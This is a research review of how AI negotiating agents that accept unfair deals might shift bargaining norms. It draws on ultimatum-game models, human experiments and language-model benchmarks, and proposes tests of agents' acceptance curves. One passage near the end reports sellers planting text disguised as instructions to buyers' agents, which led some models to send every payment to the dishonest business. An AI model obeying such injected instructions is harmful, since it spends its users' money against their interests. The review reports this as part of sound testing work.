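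A simplified calculation shows how much recognition this takes. Suppose a proposer recognises a responder's type with probability $s$, and then offers half to a retaliator and only $1-x$ to an exploitable agent. Unrecognised responders face greedy demands in a fraction $G$ of encounters, and retaliators refuse all of them. A retaliator gains $x-\tfrac12$ over an exploitable agent when recognised and loses $G(1-x)$ on average when not. Refusing therefore pays if

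$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{G\,(1-x)}{x-\tfrac12}.$$

| Greedy share among uninformed proposers | Recognition needed, 60% demand | 75% demand | 90% demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 29% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Agents that refuse extreme demands can survive even if proposers only occasionally recognise them. In a population where every uninformed proposer asks for 90%, these retaliators do better than agents that accept, as long as proposers recognise them more than one time in five. Refusing mild demands is harder to sustain, because turning down a 60:40 split gives up 40% of the pie, while a reputation for refusing it gains only 10%.

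People seem to recognise refusers to some extent. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people used cues to predict, with some success, who would reject offers, even without reputations. They also note that people's refusals depend on whether a person or a computer chose the split, and on which other splits the proposer could have chosen. These differences make sense if refusal is aimed at someone who can respond to it, but a fixed dislike of unequal outcomes would not produce them.

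The model has limits as an account of fair conventions. It treats the recognition rate as fixed, although responders with low minimums would rather hide them and those with high minimums would rather show them. Half is also not a natural stopping point when proposers know every minimum, as Nowak and colleagues had noted of their own model. Akdeniz and van Veelen believe offers would stay at or below half in practice because the proposer moves first and can commit more easily, but they didn't model this. According to the abstract of the published version, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023), the data reject models in which refusing has no benefit but don't rule out commitment.

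### What companies select for

A company that deploys bargaining software tests its agents, keeps some versions, and changes or withdraws others. The measure it uses to decide plays the role that earnings play in the evolutionary models, and some measures penalise refusal far more than earnings do.

Suppose a tenth of sellers demand 90% of the pie and the rest ask for half. A company compares a buying agent that accepts every offer with one that refuses the 90% demands. In the last column, the buyer can move on to another seller after a refusal but loses 5% of the pie each time.

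| Buying agent | Conversations that end in a deal | Average gain with one seller | Average gain if it can move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Refuses greedy demands | 90% | 0.45 | 0.497 |

With a single seller, the firm agent, which refuses unfair offers, earns about 2% less than the soft agent, which accepts them, and closes 10% fewer deals. If the company expanded each version in proportion to its success, the ratio of soft to firm copies would double in about 32 rounds when success is measured by earnings and in about seven when it is measured by deals closed. If buyers can move on to another seller, the firm agent earns 8% more for its users, but a company that counts deals per conversation still picks the soft one. Reputation creates the same conflict between the two measures, because better future offers raise earnings without raising the share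 of conversations that end in a deal.

The idea that companies choose agents this way is conjecture, and the available evidence is indirect. It concerns how language models behave and how researchers score them. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain as suppliers and retailers, then compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The models were more inclined than the people to agree, as if any deal were better than none. Kirshner and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it rewards positive and cooperative responses. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without such training.

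High agreement rates can hide bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9% ended in agreement. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But the high agreement rate doesn't prove that the agents gave in easily, since they typically exchanged offers for about three rounds before settling.

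Liang and Xu also found that companies can change how an agent bargains without retraining it. Among the factors they varied, the patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A company that tries several prompts and keeps the one that closes the most deals would be selecting among bargaining strategies, even if the model stayed the same.

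Choosing negotiating agents by how many deals they close would favour agents that tend to accept worse terms, although an agent can be friendly without giving in. The clearest evidence is in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, for which Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, all using GPT-4o-mini, and set the agents against each other in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with instructions that emphasised warmth reached deals more often, but within completed deals they claimed less for themselves, while dominant agents claimed more.

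Selecting agents by total earnings would not always have favored the firmer ones. In negotiations over several issues, such as a rental contract, warm agents earned more overall because they avoided so many failed negotiations. Here too, refusing deals lowered total earnings, this time among software agents. The competition scored agents on how much they claimed, how much value both sides created, what impression they left and how few turns they took. The last two criteria give an agent little reason to hold out.

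Benchmarks have begun to measure deal rate separately from how much of the gain an agent obtains. *TERMS Bench* tested 13 agents and found that the leading models nearly all close deals but differ in how much of the gain they obtain. Selecting among those models by deal rate would have little effect, because their rates differ little, and it would not stop a softer version from replacing a firmer one. Anthropic's account of its employee market leads with the number and total value of deals as signs of success, alongside the price and fairness comparisons described earlier.

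Unlike an individual retaliator, a company that represents enough buyers keeps part of the benefit of deterrence. Suppose all other buyers accept everything. A company with 1% of buyers can only lower the acceptance rate of a 90% demand from 100% to 99%, so sellers keep making that demand and the company's users lose the 10% they refuse. A company with half of all buyers can lower the rate to 50%, below the 56% needed for that demand to earn sellers more than asking for half in a single encounter. Once sellers respond by asking for half, the company's users get 50% of the pie from each deal instead of 10%, and so do the buyers who never refused.

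## How people bargain after meeting programmed partners

The evolutionary and learning models assume that bargainers move towards whatever earns more. Experimenters can test whether people do this by replacing some of each participant's partners with computer programs that concede at a chosen rate.

In *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, Winter and Zamir (2005) had people play the ultimatum game with each other and with programs. Some programs favoured an equal split, while others stayed close to the selfish equilibrium, in which the proposer keeps much more than the responder gets. People behaved significantly differently depending on which programs were present, and Winter and Zamir take this as support for an evolutionary explanation of how people play the game.

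This is close to a market that mixes people with software, but it doesn't isolate the effect of partners who accept low offers. A program that follows the selfish equilibrium in both roles accepts low offers and also makes them. People who become greedier after meeting it may be taking advantage of what it accepts or copying what it offers.

A minority of exploitable partners would also be hard to notice in a short experiment. If retaliators accept a 90% demand half the time, that demand earns more on average than an equal split when more than one partner in nine is exploitable. If 30% are, it averages 0.585 of the pie instead of 0.5, but a proposer would have to make it about 100 times before the gain reached twice its standard error. *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of experiments (Cooper and Kagel, 2013), reports that people typically play the ultimatum game ten times. People who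 change their offers within ten rounds are probably reacting to something other than average earnings.

Changed expectations about other people are one possible explanation for how people bargain after meeting programmed partners. *Expectations and Fairness in a Simple Bargaining Experiment* (Harrison and McCabe, 1996) compared two explanations for why people don't play the ultimatum game as theory predicts. Either they care about fairness, or they lack common knowledge of each other's rationality, beliefs and motives. The results strongly supported the second explanation. If proposers are generous partly because they don't know what responders will accept, meeting a few responders who accept low offers could change their offers well before the extra earnings from offering less became clear.

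### Proposers who know the odds

In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) removed most of the reasons for generosity. They had 634 students at three Chinese universities each make 200 offers to a computer, dividing 200 points each time. The students knew that the computer couldn't receive money and that its chance of accepting a given offer never changed. In every round, 425 of them saw these chances on the screen, while the other 209 had to learn them from experience.

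| Offer | Proposer keeps | Computer accepts | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 44% | 66 |
| 100 | 100 | 55% | 55 |
| 150 | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

For a proposer, this is like meeting a population in which 44% of partners accept a quarter of the pie, 11% insist on half and the rest insist on more. Asking for 75% earns a fifth more on average than asking for half, so a proposer who wanted to maximize earnings would offer a quarter every time.

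Students who saw the odds offered 74.4 on average, and those who didn't offered 90.8. Both averages fell by only about four points between the first 50 rounds and the last 50. An estimated 62% of offers were the lowest possible when students knew the odds, compared with 37% when they didn't. These estimates are based on the average and spread of the offers, and they assume that hardly anyone gave away the whole pie.

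Some students adjusted immediately. About 17% of those who saw the odds offered 50 in all 200 rounds, and another 12% nearly always did. Nobody who had to learn the odds offered 50 every time.

Learning which offers earned the most was difficult because the result of a single bargain depends so much on luck. A proposer would have to try offers of 50 and 100 about 265 times each before the difference in average earnings reached twice its standard error. Qi and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Brenner and Vriend, who had argued that the learning problem is too hard for proposers to find the best offer.

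That doesn't explain why students who could read the odds still offered too much, so Qi and colleagues gave everybody two more tests. In one, students guessed ten times whether a random number would be 1 or 0, with a 70% chance of 1. The best strategy is to guess 1 every time, but 52% of students mixed their guesses. Among students who knew the computer's odds, those who had mixed their guesses offered 81.3 on average, compared with 66.9 for the rest.

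The other test measured attitudes to risk. When students knew the odds, those who were seriously risk-averse, or whose answers were too irregular to classify, offered 79.2, while the others offered 67.4. Even after allowing for both tests, Qi and colleagues unexpectedly found that women offered about nine points more than men.

Risk aversion can justify an equal offer in a single bargain. Someone who values money in proportion to its square root would rather offer 100 points, with a 55% chance of keeping 100, than offer 50, with a 44% chance of keeping 150. But much of the luck averages out over 200 rounds, and a proposer who always offered 50 would have about a 96% chance of earning more than one who always offered 100. Students who treated each round as a separate gamble gave up money for very little extra safety.

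The experiment may exaggerate how reluctant people are to be greedy. The most profitable offer was also the lowest one available, so any mistake raised the average offer. If the best offer had been in the middle of the range, students would have erred in both directions. The stakes were also tiny, since offering 100 instead of 50 cost a student less than one US cent per round on average.

### How slowly demands might rise

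We can use these results to estimate how long a round of copying in the evolutionary models would take among people. If the four-point fall in offers came from students switching from 100 to 50, about 8% or 9% of them switched over 150 bargains. Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy that earns a fifth more would spread by that much in two or three rounds of copying. One round of copying would then correspond to roughly 50 to 75 bargains, which is close to the slower of the two rates in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations. The comparison is loose because the students couldn't see what anyone else earned.

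A market could therefore stay mostly fair for some time after greedy pricing had become more profitable. Bicycle sellers who judge prices by their own sales might deal with hundreds of buyers without noticing that $76 had become the better price.

Better information would shorten the delay. A seller whose software displayed acceptance rates would be in the same position as the students who saw the odds, and more than a quarter of those students chose the greediest offer nearly every time. Software that pooled the results of a thousand sellers could test two prices 265 times each in a single round. Even if most sellers hesitated, the quick ones would fill the record with high demands, which lead buyers to concede in Young's model.

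### Partners who can't refuse

The computers in the experiment by Qi and colleagues turned down more than half of the lowest offers, but the dictator game can show how people treat a partner who accepts everything, because one player divides the money and the other has no say. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that compared it with the ultimatum game. The most common offer fell from half to nothing when the other player couldn't refuse. Some people still split the money equally, but fear of refusal clearly accounts for much of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

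The recipients in that experiment were people. Proposers have less reason to be kind to a machine, which gains nothing from a generous offer. A shopping agent that gives in easily is a mixed case, because its owner pays for every concession. Some sellers might avoid exploiting it for the owner's sake, while others might think only of the software. We can't tell from the experiment by Qi and colleagues which reaction is more common, because nobody behind the computers could lose money.

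Cooper and Kagel also describe an experiment by Blount in which people were willing to accept less when a computer had picked the split at random than when a proposer had chosen it. When a disinterested third party chose the split, they demanded about as much as they did from a proposer. This suggests that people object to someone's decision to treat them unfairly. A company that sets its negotiating agent to ask for 90% has made such a decision, so buyers might refuse the agent as they would refuse a person, provided they recognized that the company had chosen the demand.

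### Responders who get used to low offers

Programmed partners that make low offers could also weaken a fairness convention by making people more willing to accept such offers. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment with two proposers for every responder, so that responders played twice as often and gained experience faster. These responders refused fewer offers than responders in groups with equal numbers of each, and people who had received low offers before were more likely to accept them. The effect was moderate and only showed up in statistical analysis.

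Cooper and Dutcher pooled data from several ultimatum experiments and found that responders became slightly more likely to accept relatively large offers, and slightly less likely to accept offers of 20% or below, between the first five rounds and the next five. One explanation is that responders learn what other people usually offer and judge each proposal against that. People's refusals already deter demands for 60% much less than demands for 80% or 90%, and this kind of learning would widen the gap.

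In *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, Andreoni and Blanchard (2002) tried to measure how much of people's refusal of offers comes from a concern for fairness. Their 120 participants made one decision a day for ten days, with 100 tokens to divide each time. Under ordinary rules, responders insisted on an average of about 20 tokens throughout.

In another version, each player's pay depended on how their earnings ranked among players in the same role. Greedy proposers therefore couldn't reduce what responders were paid as a group, and refusing an offer could only lower a responder's rank. The average minimum offer that responders would accept fell to about 10 tokens by the last round, but no more than 40% of responders were willing to take one token or less in any round. Andreoni and Blanchard attribute about half of the departures from selfish play to fairness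 and the rest to imperfect learning. If they are right, some of the retaliation that protects a fair convention among people could fade with practice, though ten rounds are too few to tell how much.

### From programs to people

Software that gives in easily would be more dangerous to a convention if people who got used to it went on to demand more from each other. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether bargaining habits carry over like this. Thirty students bargained over lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize. In each pair, one player's prize was $40 and the other's was $10. Both made a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each player either repeated their own or accepted the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, neither got anything.

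When one player's prize is $40 and the other's is $10, two ways of splitting the lottery tickets could each seem fair. A 50:50 split gives both players the same chance of winning, while a split of 20% to the $40 player and 80% to the $10 player gives each an expected $8. Roth and Schoumaker used programmed partners to push some students towards the first split and others towards the second.

The students played 25 games and believed throughout that they were facing people. In two groups of ten, the partners in the first 15 games were programs. To promote the 20:80 split, the programs facing $40 players demanded at least 75% of the tickets and never backed down, while those facing $10 players accepted as little as 20%. To promote the 50:50 split, the programs facing $10 players demanded 45% to 50% and never backed down, while those facing $40 players accepted any offer of at least half. A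 third group of ten played only with each other.

In the last ten games, everyone bargained with people from their own group. The averages below cover only games that ended in a deal.

| Partners in the first 15 games | $40 player's share | $10 player's share | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs promoting 20:80 | 27.3% | 69.5% | 9 of 50 |
| People | 43.2% | 55.7% | 15 of 50 |
| Programs promoting 50:50 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 9 of 50 |

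The effect lasted through all ten games played after the programs were removed, with no significant trend. Only 5 of the 41 deals in the 20:80 group were equal splits, compared with 32 of 41 in the 50:50 group. A $40 player from the 20:80 group settled for an expected $10.92 per deal, over $6 less than a $40 player who had bargained only with people.

The habits lasted because each side's expectations made the other's correct. Suppose the $10 player demands 80% and the $40 player demands half. The $40 player can give in and get 20%. Repeating the demand is better only if the chance that the other player holds firm is below 60%, and after 15 games against programs that never gave in, that chance must seem much higher. The $10 player can take half for certain, so repeating the demand for 80% is better only if the other player has more than a 62.5% chance of giving in. After 15 games against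 programs that gave in, that seems very likely. So the $10 player insists and the $40 player gives in, as each expected.

That 62.5% is also the ceiling for an 80% demand under total refusal. In Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, each player's early partners were all equally soft or all equally stubborn, so the students had far more reason to change their expectations than people would in a market where one partner in ten was soft. Each player could also see how the other had behaved in the last five games against the programs, so a $10 player knew the other had been giving in and didn't have to rely on habit. Without these records, the effect might have been weaker or faded sooner.

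### Habits that fade

In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues told people when they were playing a computer, then watched them bargain with each other for longer. Sixteen groups of 12 people played a version of the Nash demand game with two unequal roles, and each person played each role half the time. One role could get up to 10 lottery tickets and the other up to 5. Equal division gave both roles 4.1 tickets, while the Nash bargaining solution gave them 8.4 and 2.9.

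Each group began with ten practice games against robots whose demands gradually approached one of four possible divisions. Although the players knew these partners were machines, they started their real games with each other close to the division the robots had led them to.

After 40 games among people, however, two of the four divisions had broken down, the equal division and the one that gave the two roles 9.9 and 2.1 tickets, the highest total. Groups that started at either one drifted towards divisions where nobody could gain by changing only their own demand. The later paper *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* cites this experiment and Roth and Schoumaker's as evidence that an induced equilibrium can have persistent effects, but in this experiment the effect lasted only where the game's incentives supported it.

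Binmore and colleagues blurred the limit on what two players could demand together, so a player could ask for slightly too much and still have some chance of success. This made it easy for demands to drift. In Roth and Schoumaker's game, a $40 player who was used to getting 20% couldn't raise that share a few tickets at a time, because the partner always repeated the same demand. This difference may explain why habits faded in the first experiment and lasted in the second, although the two also differed in length and in what players knew about each other.

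When equals divide a sum of money, the Nash bargaining solution is half each. In that case, the pressure that broke up equal division in this lopsided game would pull people back towards it once the soft partners had gone. This might not happen if those partners stayed in the market.

The players also found the best demand quickly, unlike the students who bargained with computers for 200 rounds. The median player responded to differences of about a tenth of a cent. All players could see the latest demands of every potential partner, and most could also see how much each possible demand would earn against them. When Binmore and colleagues removed the earnings information for some additional groups, behaviour hardly changed. People may adjust faster when they can see what a whole population is doing, as they could on a platform that published recent bids, than when they can learn only from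 their own results.

After the last game, Binmore and colleagues asked the players what demand would be fair. The median answer in each group was close to the group's median demand at the end of play, even in groups that had moved far from where the robots had started them. If people in a market adjust their idea of fairness in the same way, those used to a 60:40 split may no longer think a demand for 60% should be refused.

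## How to measure how exploitable deployed AI agents are

In the experiments with programmed partners, researchers decided how readily the programs gave in. Nobody sets that rate directly in a shopping agent built on a language model, so even its developer has to test the agent to learn it.

### Testing one agent

Take an agent that buys used bicycles. The tester tells it that its owner will pay up to $80 and gives it good evidence that the seller would accept $40, so the agent can work out what share of the $40 gain any price would take. The test then has four steps:

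1. A scripted seller names one final price, picked at random from a range that runs from the fair $60 to a little above $80.
2. The tester repeats each price many times, in fresh conversations and in several wordings.
3. The tester records whether the agent accepts, refuses or gives no usable answer.
4. Plotting how often the agent accepts against the share demanded gives its acceptance curve.

Researchers have used most of these steps in ultimatum games. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had 40 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B accept or reject offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers every whole-number offer below half the pot, with pots of different sizes and several equivalent wordings. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran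 each configuration 100 times and summarized the results as a "switching point", the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time.

The switching point shows the largest demand that an agent usually accepts, but this may not be the demand that earns a seller the most. Suppose an agent accepts 80% demands four times in five and 90% demands three times in five. Its switching point is an offer of 10% or less, yet a seller who demands 90% averages 54% of the gain, compared with 64% for one who demands 80%. Measuring the full curve is therefore worth the extra trials, because it shows which demand has the highest average return.

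A hundred trials of each demand may not be enough. If partners always accept fair demands, they must accept 60% demands less than 83% of the time to deter them. An agent that accepts 80 of 100 such demands could plausibly have a true acceptance rate between 72% and 88%, which could be on either side of that limit. With 800 acceptances in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to between 77.5% and 82.5%, and its upper end is just below the limit.

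The tester should also measure how often the agent gives in when the seller repeats a demand. An agent that refuses a 90% demand four times in five and remembers nothing between conversations has an 89% chance of accepting at least once if the seller opens ten conversations.

Evaluators should count unusable answers separately from refusals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between language models and other kinds of negotiating software, gives each model 90 seconds per call and two retries before it forfeits the day's negotiation. The seller loses a sale after a forfeit just as after a refusal, but a faster server would prevent the forfeit, so it is poor evidence of retaliation. The testing software can also misread a good answer. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) checked one model's unstructured negotiations by hand and corrected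 such errors. The model's corrected success rate was about 97%, and the gap between it and the second model was much smaller than they had first thought.

### From single agents to a market

The exploitable share, $e$, is a fraction of encounters, so each product is weighted by how often it bargains. Most agents fall somewhere between fully exploitable and completely firm. If we called an agent exploitable whenever it accepts a 60% demand more than half the time, typical human responders would also count as exploitable, since they accepted 79% of such demands in the $10 experiment.

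We can avoid choosing a cut-off by averaging the acceptance curves. If $w_i$ is the share of encounters in which the partner is of type $i$, and $q_i(x)$ is how often that type accepts a demand of $x$, the effective acceptance curve of the population is

$$P(x)=\sum_i w_i\,q_i(x).$$

A greedy demand $x$ earns more on average than a fair one if $x\,P(x) > \tfrac12 P(\tfrac12)$, where the factor $P(\tfrac12)$ accounts for the occasional refusal of fair offers.

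Suppose a bicycle market has 1,000 buyers. 900 bargain in person once a month, 60 use Agent A, a firm bargainer, and 40 use Agent B, a soft one. Each copy of either agent bargains six times a month. Agent B therefore represents 4% of the buyers but accounts for 16% of the encounters. Agent A accounts for 24%, and people bargaining in person account for the remaining 60%. In the table below, the rates for people come from the $10 experiment, and those for the two agents are invented.

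| Share demanded | People accept | Agent A accepts | Agent B accepts | Effective rate | Demander's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 0.488 |
| 60% | 79% | 60% | 100% | 77.8% | 0.467 |
| 70% | 45% | 20% | 90% | 46.2% | 0.323 |
| 80% | 27% | 5% | 80% | 30.2% | 0.242 |
| 90% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 21.6% | 0.194 |

No greedy demand earns more than the fair one here, because Agent A refuses 60% demands more often than people do, which offsets Agent B's greater willingness to accept them. If an update made Agent A accept 60% demands as often as Agent B does, the effective acceptance rate for those demands would rise to 87.4%. A 60% demand would then earn 0.524 on average, about 7% more than a fair one. Counting buyers instead of encounters would give an advantage of only 1%.

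The same numbers also give a value of $e$, the exploitable share, for the slope condition, but in a partly yielding population that value depends on the demand. People accept a 90% demand 20% of the time and Agent B accepts it 60% of the time, which is halfway between people and an agent that always accepts. Agent B's 16% of encounters therefore count as an exploitable share of 8% for a 90% demand, and as the full 16% for a 60% demand.

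Averaging also assumes that sellers can't tell the products apart. A seller who recognised Agent B would demand 80% from it and earn 0.64 on average, even while the market's effective curve still looked safe.

### Do language models refuse unfair offers?

Published tests differ widely on how exploitable AI agents are. Corazzini and colleagues tested one model as a responder, Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. It accepted practically any positive offer from pots of 2 to 10 units. Yet when the prompts identified the players as a man or a woman, its own offers averaged between 46% and 48% of the pot. This kind of exploitable agent is the hardest to notice because it offers a nearly equal split but also accepts very low offers.

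In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025), simulated people playing a single ultimatum game offered 41 out of 100 on average, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones. Each agent's prompt told it to be a real person whose profile came from an international survey. The refusals therefore show that a language model can imitate a human who turns down an unfair offer. A shopping agent has a different job, and its prompt may not mention fairness.

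Even the simulated people became easier to exploit over time. When 300 pairs played for ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40% of the total to 26.9%. Refusals peaked at 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%. An offer of 26.9% leaves the proposer with about 73%, and a population deters that demand only if it refuses it more than about 32% of the time. Comparing these refusal rates is rough, because the average covers many different offers and refusing in the last round can't win a better offer later. Still, a tester who stopped after one round would have judged these agents hard to exploit.

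Accepting a generous offer is sensible, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is exploitable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The language models accepted most offers. However, every group contained only one kind of player, so the models received offers only from copies of themselves, and those offers were generous. Some gave away five chips for each one requested, and many would have left the proposer with a loss.

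The result does suggest that these models concede too much when they make the offers. With three colours of chip, GPT-4o groups still achieved 62% of the best possible total gain and human groups 59%, because whatever one player conceded went to another. Against a partner that didn't concede in return, a model with this habit would lose a lot. To measure how a model responds to greed, however, a tester has to send it greedy offers, because its copies rarely make them.

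### Do weaker models get worse deals?

In Anthropic's employee market, 44 items sold in both mixed runs, once with Opus 4.5 acting for the seller and once with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic found that Opus, the stronger model, got $3.64 more per item on average. In the most striking case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35.

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, differences in strength also mattered between models from the same company. The buyer got 35% of the gain when GPT-5-mini bought from the stronger GPT-5.2, and 52% when the roles were reversed.

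When models from different companies bargain, the stronger one doesn't always win. Against the top models from OpenAI and Google, Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model in the experiment, took about 60% of the gain as a buyer. As a seller it kept only 27% on average, and 21% against Google's Gemini-3-Pro. A single exploitability score for Qwen3-Max wouldn't show this difference, so a tester needs a separate acceptance curve for each role.

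Among the weakest models in this experiment, the two that don't reason step by step before answering made most of the loss-making deals. One side made a loss in 36% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model of the same tier that does reason. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) notes that Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in consumer deals, where agents ignored their users' budget limits. It also reports that exploitative patterns persist among newer models.

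If every partner who isn't exploitable refuses an unfair demand, demanding a share $x$ of the gain earns more on average than an even split only when more than $1/(2x)$ of partners are exploitable. This threshold is at least half as long as nobody can get more than the whole gain, but agents that accept losses can lower it. Suppose a buyer's agent pays $100 for a bicycle that is worth $80 to the buyer. A seller who would have accepted $40 gains $60, or one and a half times the $40 there was to share. Asking $100 then earns more on average than an even split once more than a third of buyers use agents like this, even if everyone else refuses. The test should therefore include prices above the buyer's limit.

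### Do agents compare offers?

Sellers who can try one buyer after another profit most from agents that accept a greedy price without looking elsewhere. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents shop around in a simulated market built for Microsoft. Assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

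Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

In the earlier search example, a tenth of buyers used soft agents, but only 1% of buyers were at risk because most of those agents compared prices. If 80% of the soft agents took the first proposal instead, 8% of buyers would be at risk. That exceeds the 5.9% at which demanding 90% of the pie becomes worthwhile for a seller who loses 5% of the pie with each new attempt.

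A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good proposals, so a test of exploitability should make the first proposal greedy and have a fair one arrive shortly afterwards. The test should also record whether the agent asks anyone else. Most of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

Easy search protects buyers only if their agents use it well. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that poorly matched businesses fill up the conversation and make early proposals more likely to be bad.

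### Do instructions and persuasion matter?

Some of Anthropic's volunteers told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't more likely to sell.

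Other instructions, such as the stated cost of delay in the supply-chain experiment, have had large effects. Even the form of the conversation mattered there. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% after Liang and Xu removed the messages and allowed only numerical offers.

The two results may be compatible. An instruction to be tough leaves toughness open to the model's interpretation, whereas a figure for the cost of waiting directly affects the value of a deal. The employee market was also too small to reveal modest effects.

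In a simpler task, a single word in the prompt can change how much an agent gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide money with a recipient who had no say. The model gave away 46% on average with a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when described as selfish.

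Zhang and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity directly, pushing it towards the pattern associated with generous or selfish choices. In the ultimatum game, pushing it in the generous direction raised the minimum offer the model would accept, and pushing it in the selfish direction lowered it. This makes sense if the selfish direction makes the model choose mainly based on how much money it receives, because accepting even a low offer pays more than rejecting it. A developer who makes an agent more self-interested may therefore make it easier to exploit.

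Emotional states can also change which offers an agent accepts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most of the models tested refused more unfair offers after researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do. An acceptance curve measured in a neutral conversation may not hold in an unpleasant one.

Sellers can try to influence an agent too. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add false awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Others inserted text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The experiment measured which business an agent chose, and a similar one could measure how much an agent would pay. Tests that use only polite, honest sellers will underestimate how much some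 agents concede.

### Why results can mislead

A marketplace trial can measure exploitability only if it records, for each item, the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Players in an ultimatum game know how much money is being divided, but a low price for an item can be fair or unfair depending on what the item is worth to each side. In Anthropic's market, one seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. The buyer's agent had announced that it could spend up to $100. If the bicycle was worth $100 to the buyer, the seller got at most 38% of the gain from the trade at the lower price. If it was worth $65 to the buyer and the seller would have accepted $11, a price of $38 split the gain equally.

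An agent that tells sellers how much its owner can spend makes it easier for them to choose a greedy demand, even if the agent later refuses it. A test with a scripted price won't reveal this, so the tester should also let the agent talk freely and check what it discloses.

Accepting a small share may also be sensible when delay reduces the gain. Suppose any gain is worth 60% less to an agent with each round of delay, and the agent expects an equal split next round. Refusing now is worth 0.4 × 50% = 20% of the total gain, so the agent should accept an offer of 25%. Liang and Xu included buyers this impatient, paired with patient sellers. In theory the buyers should have received about 13% of the gain, but the models playing them got 40%. A tester who compared that 40% only with an equal split would conclude that the buyers were weak, although they did much better than theory predicts. To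 keep impatience from affecting the measurement, the tester should make sure the agent knows that waiting won't reduce its gain. A realistic test should instead use the owner's actual losses from delay and compare the agent's choices with the best it could do.

Results from one model are also weak evidence about another. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one. Most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, now have successors. A product's acceptance curve can change whenever its developer replaces the model or edits the prompt, so a tester has to measure the product as sold and repeat the test after each update.

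### How much bargaining do AI agents do?

Companies already use such agents for real purchases. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Alibaba offers an agent that negotiates prices with suppliers, and another agent bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. Albayaydh and Zhao say that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a technical standard from Google that lets one company's software delegate tasks to another's and negotiate with it.

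These figures count suppliers and adopters, and an organisation can adopt a standard without using it to bargain. The precise counts of negotiations come from experiments. Liang and Xu give a total of 182,812 for the competition by Vaccaro and colleagues, up from about 120,000 in an earlier version of the paper. The four runs of Anthropic's market produced 782 transactions. Researchers choose how often each agent bargains in an experiment, so these totals can't be used to estimate an agent's share of a real market.

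We therefore can't yet estimate $e$ from this evidence. To estimate it for one market, we would need the fraction of encounters in which each software product decides whether to accept, and an acceptance curve for each product measured with its real instructions. We would also need to count failed negotiations, because completed sales leave out the refusals.

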